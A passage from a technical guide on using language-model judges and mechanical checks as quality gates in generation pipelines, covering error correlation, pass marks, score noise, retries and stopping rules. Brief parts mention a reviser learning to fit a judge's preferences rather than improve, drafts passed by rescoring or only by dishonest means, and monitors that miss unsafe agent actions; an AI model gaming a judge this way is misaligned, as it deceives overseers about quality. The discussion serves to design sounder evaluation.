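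0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

or 15%. The weaker gate therefore removes more of the judge's mistakes than a second judge would.

This result assumes that the 0.39 correlation from Kohli's sentence-pair task also holds for chapters, and that the check's errors are fully independent of the judge's. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, both a pattern and a judge could miss an indirect reference to a date. If the correlation between the check and the judge were only 0.1, the two would together pass 17.3% of bad drafts, and the check would lose its advantage.

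The second gate also adds false rejections. Suppose each judge rejects 10% of good drafts, with the same correlation of 0.39, and the check rejects 15% of them independently. With two gates that reject shares *a* and *b* of good drafts, the total is *a* + *b* minus the share that both reject. For the judge and the check, this is

0.10 + 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.235

The two judges reject more of the same good drafts, so their total is lower.

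| Gates | Bad drafts accepted | Good drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Two judges | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| Judge and independent check | 15.0% | 23.5% |

If half of all drafts are good, replacing the second judge with this check prevents about 1.1 false passes per 100 drafts but causes 4 more false rejections. The swap is worthwhile only if a false pass does nearly four times as much harm as a false rejection. A check that rejects almost no good drafts, such as a parser, would leave the total false-rejection rate at about 10% and beat the second judge on both measures. False rejections also accumulate across checks, so ten independent checks that each reject only 3% of good drafts together reject 26%.

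Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the same effect in gates that screen the actions of AI agents. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked, and both missed the same 5.2%, while independent errors would have given 1.1%. A set of pattern rules and one judge both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. This was only 7 of 560 actions, and Yang's formal tests did not establish independence. The rules also missed 52.9% of such actions in an area they weren't designed for. Adding more rules reduced the rules' misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A builder should therefore choose checks that catch what the judge misses, even if other checks would catch more faults on their own.

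### Returning findings to the generator

A failed check should return the name of the rule, the exact place in the draft and the evidence. For the invented chapter, it could return the sentence with the date, its paragraph number and the entry in the facts file. The generator can then change one sentence instead of rewriting the chapter. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, reports the failed check and the recorded evidence. If the settings refer to a rule that doesn't exist, its program reports a grading error instead of an agent failure.

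A judge's critique should connect each fault to a passage and a requirement. Anthropic's judge wrote that the music program lacked controls for its instruments and effects, that these were core interactions, and that the specification explicitly called for them. This critique shows what to build and why the omission matters more than a cosmetic fault. In fiction, a complaint that "the middle drags" is more useful if the judge identifies the scenes and what they repeat. If the judge must also quote the draft, ordinary code can check that the quotation is in the text. If it isn't, the pipeline can discard the complaint or ask again.

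Examples of failing output can also help. In Wang and Kong's pilot, a small model that received only lists of missing items proposed the same vague change for more than ten rounds. It began to make progress after they added one verbatim example. In their later experiment, runs with only a summary of earlier attempts also improved, so other kinds of feedback can be useful too.

In Wahi's loop, a change that fails the mechanical checks goes back to the Optimizer before it reaches the Teacher. If the Teacher rejects a change, the revised version starts again at the mechanical checks, because a repair can introduce a new fault. If the measured pass rate falls, the Critic examines the cases that newly fail, and the Teacher receives both these and the original failures. Without the original failures, the Teacher might reject a correct repair because its input wouldn't show the problem being repaired.

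The Optimizer keeps its conversation history across these retries, so earlier objections stay in its context. This makes revision more efficient, but also lets the Optimizer learn what this particular Teacher accepts. Wahi warns that a change accepted on the third attempt may be an improvement on the earlier attempts, or may only fit the Teacher's preferences more closely.

The pipeline also has to protect text that was already right. *Aegix Pulse* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a system for social-media posts in which a repair must leave verified facts, the task definition and unaffected text unchanged, but the paper's experiment did not test this feature. A novel pipeline could enforce it by comparing the text before and after the repair and flagging edits outside the passages that the generator had to repair.

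### When the check and the judge disagree

If a draft fails a check but the judge approves it, the pipeline's response should depend on what the check establishes. A program that doesn't parse can't run, however highly the judge rates its structure. If the check finds a wrong date, the pipeline needs to ask a narrower question about who gives the date and why. If it finds an overused phrase, the pipeline can let the generator decide whether to keep it.

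Verification can also fail because of problems outside the draft. *AgentBetta* (2026), a design for adaptive agents, lists a missing tool, a lack of permission, a resource limit and an execution error as possible causes. Rewriting correct code won't fix any of these, so the pipeline should check for them before it requests a revision.

It is normal for the judge to object to work that passes every check, because the checks cover so little. But a judge that has read a program without running it may be reacting to its style. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes this weakness in methods that assess code without running it, and also notes that tests can be brittle and take effort to set up. If the judge's objection is a factual claim, such as that a record button captures no sound, a script can test it, and the builder can add that script to the permanent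 checks. A script can't test an objection to a character's motive, so that remains a matter of judgement.

Some disagreements between mechanical checks and judges disappear when each assesses something different. *on slop 1* describes a blogger's work on removing machine-like prose from essays. In blind comparisons, the blogger preferred the human text to the model-written version in 90% of cases, but a single language-model judge preferred it in only 5%. The blogger replaced this judge with a scan for stylistic habits and several critics, each looking for one kind of fault in the reasoning. After six rounds, the scan usually found almost nothing. The critics nearly always still found faults, but very few were critical.

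In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, the blogger clearly preferred the revised text to a single rewrite by a strong model, and preferred it to the human originals about as often as chance would predict. The blogger was the only rater, recognised some of the originals, and found the revised prose a little flat. The test suggests that dividing the work between the scan and the critics can help with prose, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

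Disagreement between judges can also be informative. Dramatica quotes a remark from autonovel's reader-panel script: "The disagreements between readers are where editorial decisions live." If two simulated readers score a chapter 9 and 5, averaging the scores to 7 hides the disagreement, which is the most useful part of the result. The pipeline should compare the readers' reasons before deciding what to revise, because one may have found a contradiction that the other missed, or the scores may only reflect different tastes.

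Asking the same judge again corrects only for random variation in its verdicts. Zhao and colleagues had a judge score 480 posts three times each. Its scores were fairly consistent, but human reviewers did not always agree with it about which version of the system was better. The reviewers also had low agreement with one another, and a third reviewer settled their differences. Consistent scores therefore do not show that a judge is accurate, and one person's opinion may not be enough to settle a question of taste.

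### When to call a person

An unattended pipeline can't ask a person about every disputed phrase, but it can set a draft aside for review when a wrong decision would do serious damage and further tests are unlikely to settle the question. In the invented chapter, the generator can correct the date if the facts file is right. But if several accepted chapters already use 1873, the facts file may be wrong, and a person should decide which date to keep because changing the file could create contradictions elsewhere. A person should also investigate when one check keeps rejecting drafts that seem sound, or when the system passes a test case that can't be passed honestly.

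When the retries run out, a clear report of the failure is more useful than a draft passed only for that reason, so the pipeline should give the person the draft, the failed check, the judge's reasons and the previous attempts. In Afoud and Wu's design, an agent that has used up its allowed rejections gives no answer and reports which level of the task failed and on what evidence. In their pilot, agents without verification answered none of ten questions and ran until they hit a limit on steps or tokens. A version with checks answered eight of the ten and declined the other two.

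Setting a draft aside works only if someone eventually looks at it. One of the judges in Yang's study often referred actions to a human reviewer. If referrals count as catches, it missed 1.4% of the actions it should have blocked; if not, it missed 9.8%. If no one is available, a novel-writing pipeline can hold the disputed chapter and continue with work that doesn't depend on it. If later chapters depend on it, the pipeline has to wait or continue with a provisional version, marked so that neither the generator nor a later judge treats it as accepted.

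## Setting a pass mark and a retry limit

A pass mark of 6.0 makes sense only if the judge would give the same draft about the same score next week, if a score of 6.0 means the same quality wherever the pipeline uses it, and if people consider drafts that score about 6.0 just good enough. A judge can rank drafts well without meeting any of these conditions.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared scores from 33 judge configurations with ratings from workers experienced in the relevant occupation. Both rated AI-written responses on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant that a response was usable without edits. The workers gave 61.1% of the responses at least a 7. All 33 judges ranked the responses better than chance, but the share they accepted at the same mark ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. A judge can be close to the workers' average score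 and still accept a different share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, yet it accepted 78.4% of the responses because its scores bunched near the mark.

The prompt also affects how high a judge scores. One fine-tuned judge scored responses 1.21 points higher than the workers did when it rated them one at a time, and 0.65 points lower when it had examples and rated several together. A pass mark that works at one stage may therefore be wrong at another, even with the same model. Autonovel's pass marks of 7.5 for plans and 6.0 for chapters come from different rubrics, so the numbers alone don't show which gate is stricter.

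Judges also often use only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings of single responses clustered near the top. If a judge gives nearly every chapter a 7 or an 8, a pass mark of 6.0 rejects almost nothing.

### Deriving a mark from labelled drafts

To derive a mark, the builder asks people to label a sample of drafts acceptable or unacceptable, has the judge score the same drafts, and counts the errors at each possible mark *t*. If a false pass costs *c*ₚ and a false rejection costs *c*ᵣ, the best mark has the lowest value of

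*c*ₚ × (false passes at *t*) + *c*ᵣ × (false rejections at *t*)

In an invented sample, people have labelled 36 chapters acceptable and 24 unacceptable.

| Mark | False passes | False rejections | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a false pass costs 3 | Cost if a false rejection costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 57 | 19 |
| 5.0 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 43 | **17** |
| 5.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 33 | 19 |
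| 6.0 | 6 | 6 | **12** | 24 | 24 |
| 6.5 | 3 | 12 | 15 | **21** | 39 |
| 7.0 | 1 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 64 |

The best pass mark is 6.0 if false passes and false rejections are equally harmful, 6.5 if a false pass is three times as harmful as a false rejection, and 5.0 if the reverse is true. When the two errors are equally harmful, 6.0 beats 5.5 by only one chapter, so the builder should check the chosen mark on labelled drafts that were not used to choose it.

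The people who score drafts should also label each one as acceptable or not. Lyu and Thompson corrected each judge's scores to match the workers' average and then applied the pass mark of 7, but the resulting acceptance rates were still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Directly fitting the probability of acceptance reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. But a constant that ignored the judge did about as well, so a correct acceptance rate doesn't show that the judge accepts the right drafts. The builder still has to count errors on individual drafts.

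The best mark also depends on the mix of drafts. Let θ be the share of new drafts that are acceptable, *q*₁ the share of acceptable drafts that the judge passes, and *q*₀ the share of unacceptable drafts that it rejects. The overall pass rate is

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

and therefore

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a human-labelled set to estimate these two rates and correct the judge's results. In the invented sample at a mark of 6.0, *q*₁ is 30/36 and *q*₀ is 18/24. If the gate passes half of the new chapters, about 43% of all the new chapters are acceptable, compared with 60% of the sample. With this mix, and if wrongly passing a chapter counts the same as wrongly failing one, a mark of 6.5 does as well as 6.0.

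A builder who can't weigh one kind of error against another can instead limit the rate of one. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled cases to set an uncertainty threshold that keeps the judge's error rate below a chosen level. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still too uncertain, the case goes to a person. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) estimates the error rate in each range of scores from a small labelled sample, then counts the unlabelled documents in each range. It picks the threshold that sends the fewest documents to a more expensive check while meeting a target accuracy. Both methods need labelled cases that resemble the new ones. Drafts that a pipeline has revised to pass the judge may not resemble labelled first drafts, so the sample should include some revised drafts.

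A judge strict enough to reject all the bad work in a test can also reject much of the good work. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 human-labelled ways of combining conflicting changes to a program. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted none of the 111 bad solutions but rejected 64 of the 181 good ones. This suits a study that needs a cautious estimate of how often a tool succeeds, but in a pipeline it would send more than a third of the good work back for unnecessary changes. The true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 2.7%, and a related judge in the same study accepted two of the four bad solutions in a small blind sample.

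### A minimum on every criterion or an average

When a judge scores several criteria, the gate can require a minimum score on each one or a minimum average. A chapter with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 4 averages 6.25, so it passes a minimum average of 6.0 even if the fault behind the 4 is serious.

Requiring 6.0 on every criterion catches this chapter but makes it more likely that a good one will fail because of noise. Suppose a chapter deserves 6.3 on all four criteria, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each score has an 84% chance of reaching 6.0, so all four reach it 50% of the time. With eight such criteria, the chapter would pass 25% of the time. The average of four scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 and reaches 6.0 98% of the time. The difference between the two rules is smaller if the judge's general impression affects all the scores together.

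A gate can combine the two rules by requiring an average of at least 6.0 and a score of at least 5.0 on every criterion. The chapter with a 4 then almost always fails, and the chapter that deserves 6.3 throughout still passes about 98% of the time. Anthropic's application-building harness sets a separate minimum for each criterion. Aegix Pulse, a system for social-media posts by Zhao and colleagues, scores a revision three times on each of five criteria and takes the median for each to limit the effect of noise. The lowest median becomes the revision's overall score for preserving what should not change.

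### Lenient and strict stages

The cost columns in the table show why a pipeline might use a lenient mark for first drafts and a strict one for the final text. A false pass on a weak first draft does limited harm because the draft will be revised anyway, while a false rejection forces a complete rewrite. A false pass on the final text reaches the reader.

This is why autonovel moves forward with imperfect chapters. Suppose a generator writes chapters that deserve a score of 5.7, and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. At a pass mark of 6.0, about one attempt in six passes, and a 24-chapter book takes about 151 attempts. At a pass mark of 5.4, the book takes about 29 attempts, and the chapters are no worse. Finishing the draft also gives later reviews a complete story to work from. A chapter that seems slow on its own may turn out to set up the ending, and polishing a scene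 is wasted if the plot later makes the scene unnecessary.

The argument is weaker for faults that later chapters will build on. Flat dialogue in chapter 3 can be fixed later, but if chapter 3 kills a character the outline needs in chapter 10, every chapter in between may have to change. A pipeline can therefore set a lenient pass mark for prose while checking facts and plot strictly. It should also check plans strictly, even though they come first.

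### Retrying until a draft passes

Suppose the mark is 6.0 and every draft has a true quality of 5.7, meaning that its average score over many readings by an unbiased judge would be 5.7. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.3, a draft passes if its noise is at least one standard deviation above zero, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.16)ⁿ

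which is 58% for five attempts. The pipeline is then more likely than not to accept a draft below the mark, although none of the rewrites was any better.

Requiring a second, fresh reading to pass as well reduces the chance of a false pass to 2.5% per attempt and about 12% over five attempts. It also lowers the pass rate of a draft with a true score of 6.3 from 84% to 71%. Only drafts that pass the first reading need a second, so the extra reading adds few calls when most drafts fail the first.

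In practice, drafts vary in quality, and a retry may produce a better one. Suppose their true quality averages 5.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 24% then pass a single reading, but about 55% of those have a true quality below 6.0, many only slightly. More retries raise the chance that some draft passes, but they don't reduce the 55% share, because every accepted draft comes from the same distribution. A second reading reduces it to about 33%.

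*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same argument about programs that pass incomplete unit tests. Resampling can't lower a test's chance of accepting a wrong program, so the test limits accuracy no matter how many attempts are allowed. Weaker models also had higher false-pass rates on the study's two benchmarks. When false passes were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

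### How much scores vary in practice

The assumed standard deviation of 0.3 is realistic for some judges and too low for others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored answers to 29 tasks 50 times each on a ten-point scale. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, twice the assumed value. Random variation accounted for 44.7% of the total variance in the scores, partly because the answers were all similarly good.

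For long fiction, *POLARIS* (2026) had GPT-5.4 score 20 stories three times each. Repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 8.3 points on a scale from −180 to +105, or 0.29 on a scale ten points wide. Only 2.6% of the variance came from the judge's inconsistency, because the stories differed so much. Judges may well be less consistent on single chapters, since the score for a whole story combined many criteria.

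In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) had Claude Opus 5 score short passages of generated prose five times each, from 0 to 10. The typical spread was between 0.45 and 0.71, depending on the rubric. If this is a standard deviation, it is about twice the assumed value; if it is the range of the five scores, the standard deviation is about 0.2 to 0.3. One passage scored 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had a spread of only 0.27, mainly because it gave nearly every passage a zero on one criterion.

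Some of the variation comes from the judge's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports standard deviations for the same text of 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Even at temperature 0, Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured 0.11 to 0.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a ten-point scale. Other judges probably vary more, because Gemini's scores averaged 9.58 and had little room to vary.

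The next table repeats the retry calculation for half and twice the assumed noise.

| Standard deviation | 5.7 drafts: one reading, five attempts | 5.7 drafts: two readings, five attempts | 6.3 draft: one reading, one attempt | 6.3 draft: two readings, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 11% | 0.3% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 12% | 84% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 39% | 69% | 48% |

If the pass mark is 6 and the judge's repeated scores for the same draft have a standard deviation of 0.6, allowing five attempts gives a pipeline whose drafts deserve a 5.7 an 84% chance of getting one accepted. Requiring each draft to pass a second reading rejects more than half of those that deserve a 6.3. The right procedure depends heavily on the standard deviation, so a builder should measure it by having the judge score 20 or 30 typical drafts five times each.

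A gate that accepts or rejects single chapters needs a stable verdict on each one, and a stable average score for the whole book isn't enough evidence of that. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that repeating an unchanged evaluation moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the individual prompts.

Noise in a judge's scores matters mostly for drafts near the pass mark. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a judge called Jev, which estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Its verdict changed between runs only when the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. A pipeline can therefore score every draft once and rescore only those within about two standard deviations of the mark, here between 5.4 and 6.6.

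### Repeated readings and their limits

Taking the median of several readings reduces noise without making the gate stricter. The median of three readings reaches the mark if at least two of them do. With noise of 0.3, 7% of drafts with a true score of 5.7 pass and 93% of those with a true score of 6.3 do, compared with 16% and 84% for a single reading. Requiring two passes out of two stops more bad drafts but rejects far more good ones. In Ono Filho's results, Claude Opus 5 judged 79 passages in two separate rounds, and the median of five readings was the same in both rounds for 91% of passages on surprise and 71% on coherence.

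Zhao and colleagues also used the three readings in Aegix Pulse to decide when to involve a person. The judge scored each post from 1 to 5 and was not told which version of the system had written it. If the three scores differed by two or more points, or if no score appeared twice, the post went to a person. The second condition is redundant for whole-number scores, since three different whole numbers always span at least two points. Few posts went to a person, because between 97% and 99% of repeated scores on the main criteria were within one point of each other.

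*PolicyLLM* (2026) uses a third judge, instead of a person, to resolve disagreements. Two judges score an answer from 0 to 5, and if their scores differ by more than one point, the program calls a third and averages all three scores. This works in an unattended pipeline, but the third judge may make the same errors as the first two.

Rereading a chapter reduces the noise in a judge's score but not the bias. Suppose the pass mark is 6 and a judge overrates ornate prose by half a point, so that an ornate chapter worth 5.7 scores 6.2 on average. With noise of 0.3, the chapter wrongly passes 75% of the time on a single reading, and using the median of five readings raises that to 89%.

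The same limit appears in real grading. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam papers four times. The standard deviation per paper was 0.52 points, and 94.7% of the papers got the same pass or fail verdict in all four runs. But the model's average score for a paper still differed from the human grade by a mean of 1.87 points. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models agreed with their own earlier scores at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, but with human raters at only 0.56 to 0.75. In Aegix Pulse, the judge found improvements from three of four changes to the system, and human reviewers confirmed the direction of only one of these. A rule that calls in a person only when readings disagree will miss errors that the judge makes consistently.

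### Limiting retries

A few failures are strong evidence of what the generator can do. With noise of 0.3, a generator whose drafts have a true score of 6.3 has a 99.6% chance of getting at least one of three past a mark of 6.0. If the true score is 5.7, all three fail 60% of the time. Three failures are therefore about 150 times as likely from the weaker drafts, and further attempts with the same method would pass mostly by luck. With noise of 0.6, three failures are only about 11 times as likely from the weaker drafts, so when the judge is noisy, it makes sense to allow more attempts or, better, to score each draft more times.

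The pipeline should count writing attempts separately from scoring attempts. If a verdict is unreadable, the judge should score the same draft again before the pipeline rewrites anything. In a pilot study, Ayyagari found that about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, usually because the response hit the length limit before the verdict appeared. Requiring a fixed output format nearly eliminated the problem. If the judge returns a score, the pipeline should keep it and combine it with any later scores for that draft. Otherwise, the pipeline could rescore a bad draft until it passes.

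What to do when the retries run out depends on why the drafts failed:

- If the drafts are close to the mark and have only local faults, the pipeline can keep the best one and continue. It should reread the leading drafts first, because the highest score is partly luck, and record that the chosen one did not pass. A later revision can then start with the weakest chapters.
- If every attempt fails for the same reason, the fault may be in the plan. No rewrite of a chapter can fix an outline that reveals the murderer too early. In Aegix Pulse, a request that changes a post's topic or audience goes back to the first stage, once the user has confirmed it. An unattended pipeline has to make this decision itself and then recheck accepted chapters that depend on the changed plan. It also needs a limit on returns to the plan, or it may alternate between planning and drafting indefinitely.
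- If the draft has a fault that would do serious harm, or nothing later can proceed without it, the pipeline should stop that part of the work and refer it to a person.

The generator can also change approach before the retries run out. In its web-design experiments, Anthropic told the generator to refine a design if the scores were improving and start again if they weren't. For a chapter, starting again might mean a new point of view or a different opening scene.

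### When the judge changes

A new version of the judge can invalidate the pass mark, even if the new version is a better model. In Ayyagari's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a fixed set of short answers an average of 8.33 out of 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 7.64. If chapter scores fell by the same 0.69 points, a draft that averaged 6.3 under the old judge would average 5.61 under the new one. With noise of 0.3, its chance of reaching 6.0 would fall from 84% to about 10%. The pipeline would start rewriting good chapters, and its log would look as if the generator had become worse.

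*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) suggests rescoring the same set of responses in every scoring period to tell a change in the judge from a change in the drafts. A pipeline's builder can do this with the labelled drafts, scoring them with the new model before switching judges and deriving a new pass mark from the existing labels. Shifting the old mark by the difference in average scores isn't enough, because the new judge may also spread its scores differently, as GPT-OSS did.

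The same test is necessary whenever the rubric, the scored examples or the text the judge receives changes. A new generator also requires a new set of labelled drafts, because the proportion of good drafts and the typical faults may both change.

A judge can change without the builder's knowledge if the program requests the "latest" version of a model. The program should request a specific version where possible and log which version responded. The builder should also save the old judge's scores, because the old model may no longer be available for comparison. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

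## Detecting a plateau and choosing which version to keep

A revision loop needs a rule for when to stop, and then a way to choose among the versions it has produced. The common stopping rules all fit into the same procedure:

```
save the original draft as version 0
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    revise the draft and save the result as version t
    score version t, or list its faults, if the rule requires it
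    apply the stopping rule
choose one of the saved versions
```

If s[t] is the judge's score for version t, the rules are:

```
FIXED NUMBER OF ROUNDS (R)
    stop if t = R

MINIMUM GAIN (g)
    stop if s[t] - s[t-1] < g

PATIENCE (k rounds, margin m)
    at the start:         best = s[0], wait = 0
    if s[t] > best + m:   best = s[t], wait = 0
    otherwise:            wait = wait + 1
    stop if wait = k

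NO MAJOR ISSUES
    stop if the judge's list of faults has none labelled "major"
```

A fixed number of rounds requires nothing from the judge, but it gives an easy chapter as many revisions as a hard one.

A minimum-gain rule works only if score differences are meaningful in size and larger than the judge's noise. *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises proposals for telescope time, combines this rule with a measure of how much the text has changed. It stops when the score has changed by less than one point and the new draft's cosine similarity to the previous one is above 0.90, or after three rounds regardless. (Cosine similarity compares the vectors that represent two texts, and is 1 when they point in the same direction.) The system requires both a small score change and high similarity because random variation could produce either one alone.

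A patience rule lets the loop continue after a bad round. With a margin of zero, the rule needs only the order of the scores. With a positive margin, small gains can add up, because the program compares each version with the last recorded best instead of the version just before it.

The "no major issues" rule needs a judge that finds serious faults and labels them consistently. A judge that finds a particular fault in 70% of its reviews has a 30% chance of missing it in any one review. Requiring two clean reviews would reduce that chance to 9% if the misses were independent, but they seldom are. In Song's experiment, every kind of reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so a review that reports no errors is weak evidence that a draft is sound. According to spokes-wiki, autonovel uses both kinds of rule. It applies plateau detection to the automated revision cycles, then runs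 a review loop until the major issues are gone.

All of these rules except the first also need a cap on the number of rounds, because a lenient margin or a judge that keeps finding faults could otherwise keep the loop running indefinitely.

No single number of rounds suits every task. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching repeatedly, gave its best answers to complex questions after two or three rounds, and a fourth made them worse. On simpler questions, every extra round lowered answer quality. Revision can also succeed after a slow start. In *GameAnything* (2026), where agents build computer games, two models improved by only 0.8 and 1.1 points after the first round of refinement, and neither gain was statistically significant. After three rounds, the gains were 14.8 and 7.6 points. A rule requiring at least two points per round would have stopped both models after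 the first.

### Stopping and choosing are separate decisions

The last version may not be the best, as in Anthropic's web-design experiments, so a pipeline should save every version and choose one only after the loop ends.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared stopping rules on 60 questions that required facts from several passages. A small Llama model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it for six rounds. Shrivastava then applied each rule to the same saved drafts, so any difference in the results came from the rule, not from random variation between drafts. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the six-round answers averaged 0.670.

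| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens used, compared with six rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Stop when the text settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Use all signals, including the judge's score | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Highest-scoring round, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

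The text counted as "settled" when its meaning, measured by cosine similarity, changed very little for two consecutive rounds. The rule that used every signal stopped earlier but cost more because it called the judge after every round. The critic never ended a run early, which illustrates why a rule based on approval needs a cap on rounds.

None of the practical stopping rules differed clearly in quality from running six rounds, but choosing the highest-scoring round seemed to help a great deal. Shrivastava concludes that knowing when to stop is easy and that finding the best round is the open problem. The size of the possible gain is uncertain, because the experiment used the same scores to pick the best round and to measure its quality. If all six drafts of an answer were equally good and the judge's scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest would still produce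 an apparent gain of about 0.115. The questions were also short and often answerable in one draft, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether revision helps a chapter.

### Eleven versions of advice for rice farmers

In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (2025), Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues had experts score every version from a long revision loop. The study used three years of data from 28 rice fields on a farm in Fukushima, Japan, including soil, weather, farming methods and yield. A statistical model predicted the yields, and a method called SHAP estimated how much each factor contributed to each prediction. In round 0, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for farmers from a chart of these estimates.

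In each of the next ten rounds, the same model considered which further analyses would improve its advice, wrote code to run them, and rewrote the advice using the results. It kept the full conversation throughout.

Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models from five companies scored all 11 versions. They rated each from 1 to 7 on clarity, conciseness, relevance to the farm, attention to costs, scientific credibility, practicality and specificity. Each evaluator received the versions in random order and didn't know which round had produced them. The table gives the average over the seven criteria.

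| Version | Crop scientists | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 3.68 | 4.78 |
| Highest-scoring round | 4.91 (round 3) | 6.21 (round 4) |
| Round 10 | 2.64 | 5.18 |

The early improvement is easy to see in the text. The first version advised farmers to choose varieties with a suitable growing period and to keep fields under shallow water in hot weather, but gave no figures. By round 3, the advice specified a daily maximum temperature above 25 °C for the first 40 days after transplanting, and water 3 to 5 cm deep in cool periods.

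Later rounds added investment returns, clusters of similar fields and simulations of financial risk. By round 10, the model had produced 93 figures. The scientists' score for conciseness fell from a high of 4.83 to 2.33, and practicality and credibility also declined. But both groups scored attention to costs higher in the late rounds, even though the data contained no prices or costs to support the model's economic advice. The criterion was whether the advice addressed costs, and even the experts rewarded advice that did so without evidence.

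The judges' scores were 1.4 to 2.3 points too high on every criterion, but the judges ranked the rounds much as the scientists did. The rank correlation ranged from 0.58 for clarity to 0.90 for credibility. The judges' highest-scoring round was within one round of the scientists' on each of the seven criteria and on the overall average.

Individual judges were less reliable. Gemini 3.0 Pro placed the peak within one round of where the scientists did on seven of these eight series, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend asking experts to score one trial run, keeping only the judges that locate the experts' peak, and excluding models from the generator's family. In later runs, the remaining judges can determine when to stop, and an expert needs to check only the chosen version.

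### Why order is enough for stopping

A constant bias in the judge's scores doesn't change the order of the versions, and it cancels out when the pipeline subtracts one round's score from the next. A patience rule with no margin would work even if the judge stretched or compressed the scale, because it depends only on which score is higher.

The right minimum gain depends on the scoring scale. From its peak to round 10, the rice advice lost 2.26 points on the scientists' scores but only 1.03 on the judges', so a threshold that suits one group's scores would not suit the other's.

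A pass mark depends on the scale and the judges' bias. With a pass mark of 5.0, the judges would have accepted the advice from round 10, which the scientists scored at 2.64. By the scientists' scores, even the version from round 3 would have failed.

The judges also made one serious ranking error, scoring round 10 above round 0 by 0.40 points when the scientists scored it 1.04 points lower. A pipeline that used the judges' scores to compare only the first and last versions would therefore have reported an improvement. With a patience of two, a loop based on the judges' average would have stopped by round 6 at the latest.

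This is a single case, with one generator, one dataset and one sequence of revisions. The rank correlation for the overall average was 0.76, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.94. A judge picking one of the 11 rounds at random would come within one round of round 3 about 27% of the time. Gemini did far better, but it was the best of 14 judges, so its lead may be partly luck. The eight series overlap, so matching seven of them is weaker evidence than seven independent successes. The peak might have come later if the model had started each round in a new conversation. For a novel, the result supports saving and comparing all the versions, but not a general rule to stop after three rounds.

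### Noise in a flat run

Suppose each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the draft's quality doesn't change. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of

0.3 × √2 = 0.42

and will show a gain of 0.3 or more 24% of the time. If the pipeline averages four readings of each version, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.21, and a gain this large appears only 8% of the time. These readings have to come from separate judge calls.

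Noise also hides real gains. If a revision improves the draft by exactly 0.3, the measured gain will be below 0.3 half the time, no matter how many readings the pipeline averages. The minimum gain should therefore be smaller than the smallest improvement the builder wants to detect.

A patience rule without a margin can keep the loop running when revisions bring no improvement. If all the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the newest of *n* versions sets a new best is 1/*n*. With a patience of two, the loop stops after two revisions only if version 0 scores higher than versions 1 and 2, which happens a third of the time. Averaging more readings does not change this, because each of the three is still equally likely to score highest.

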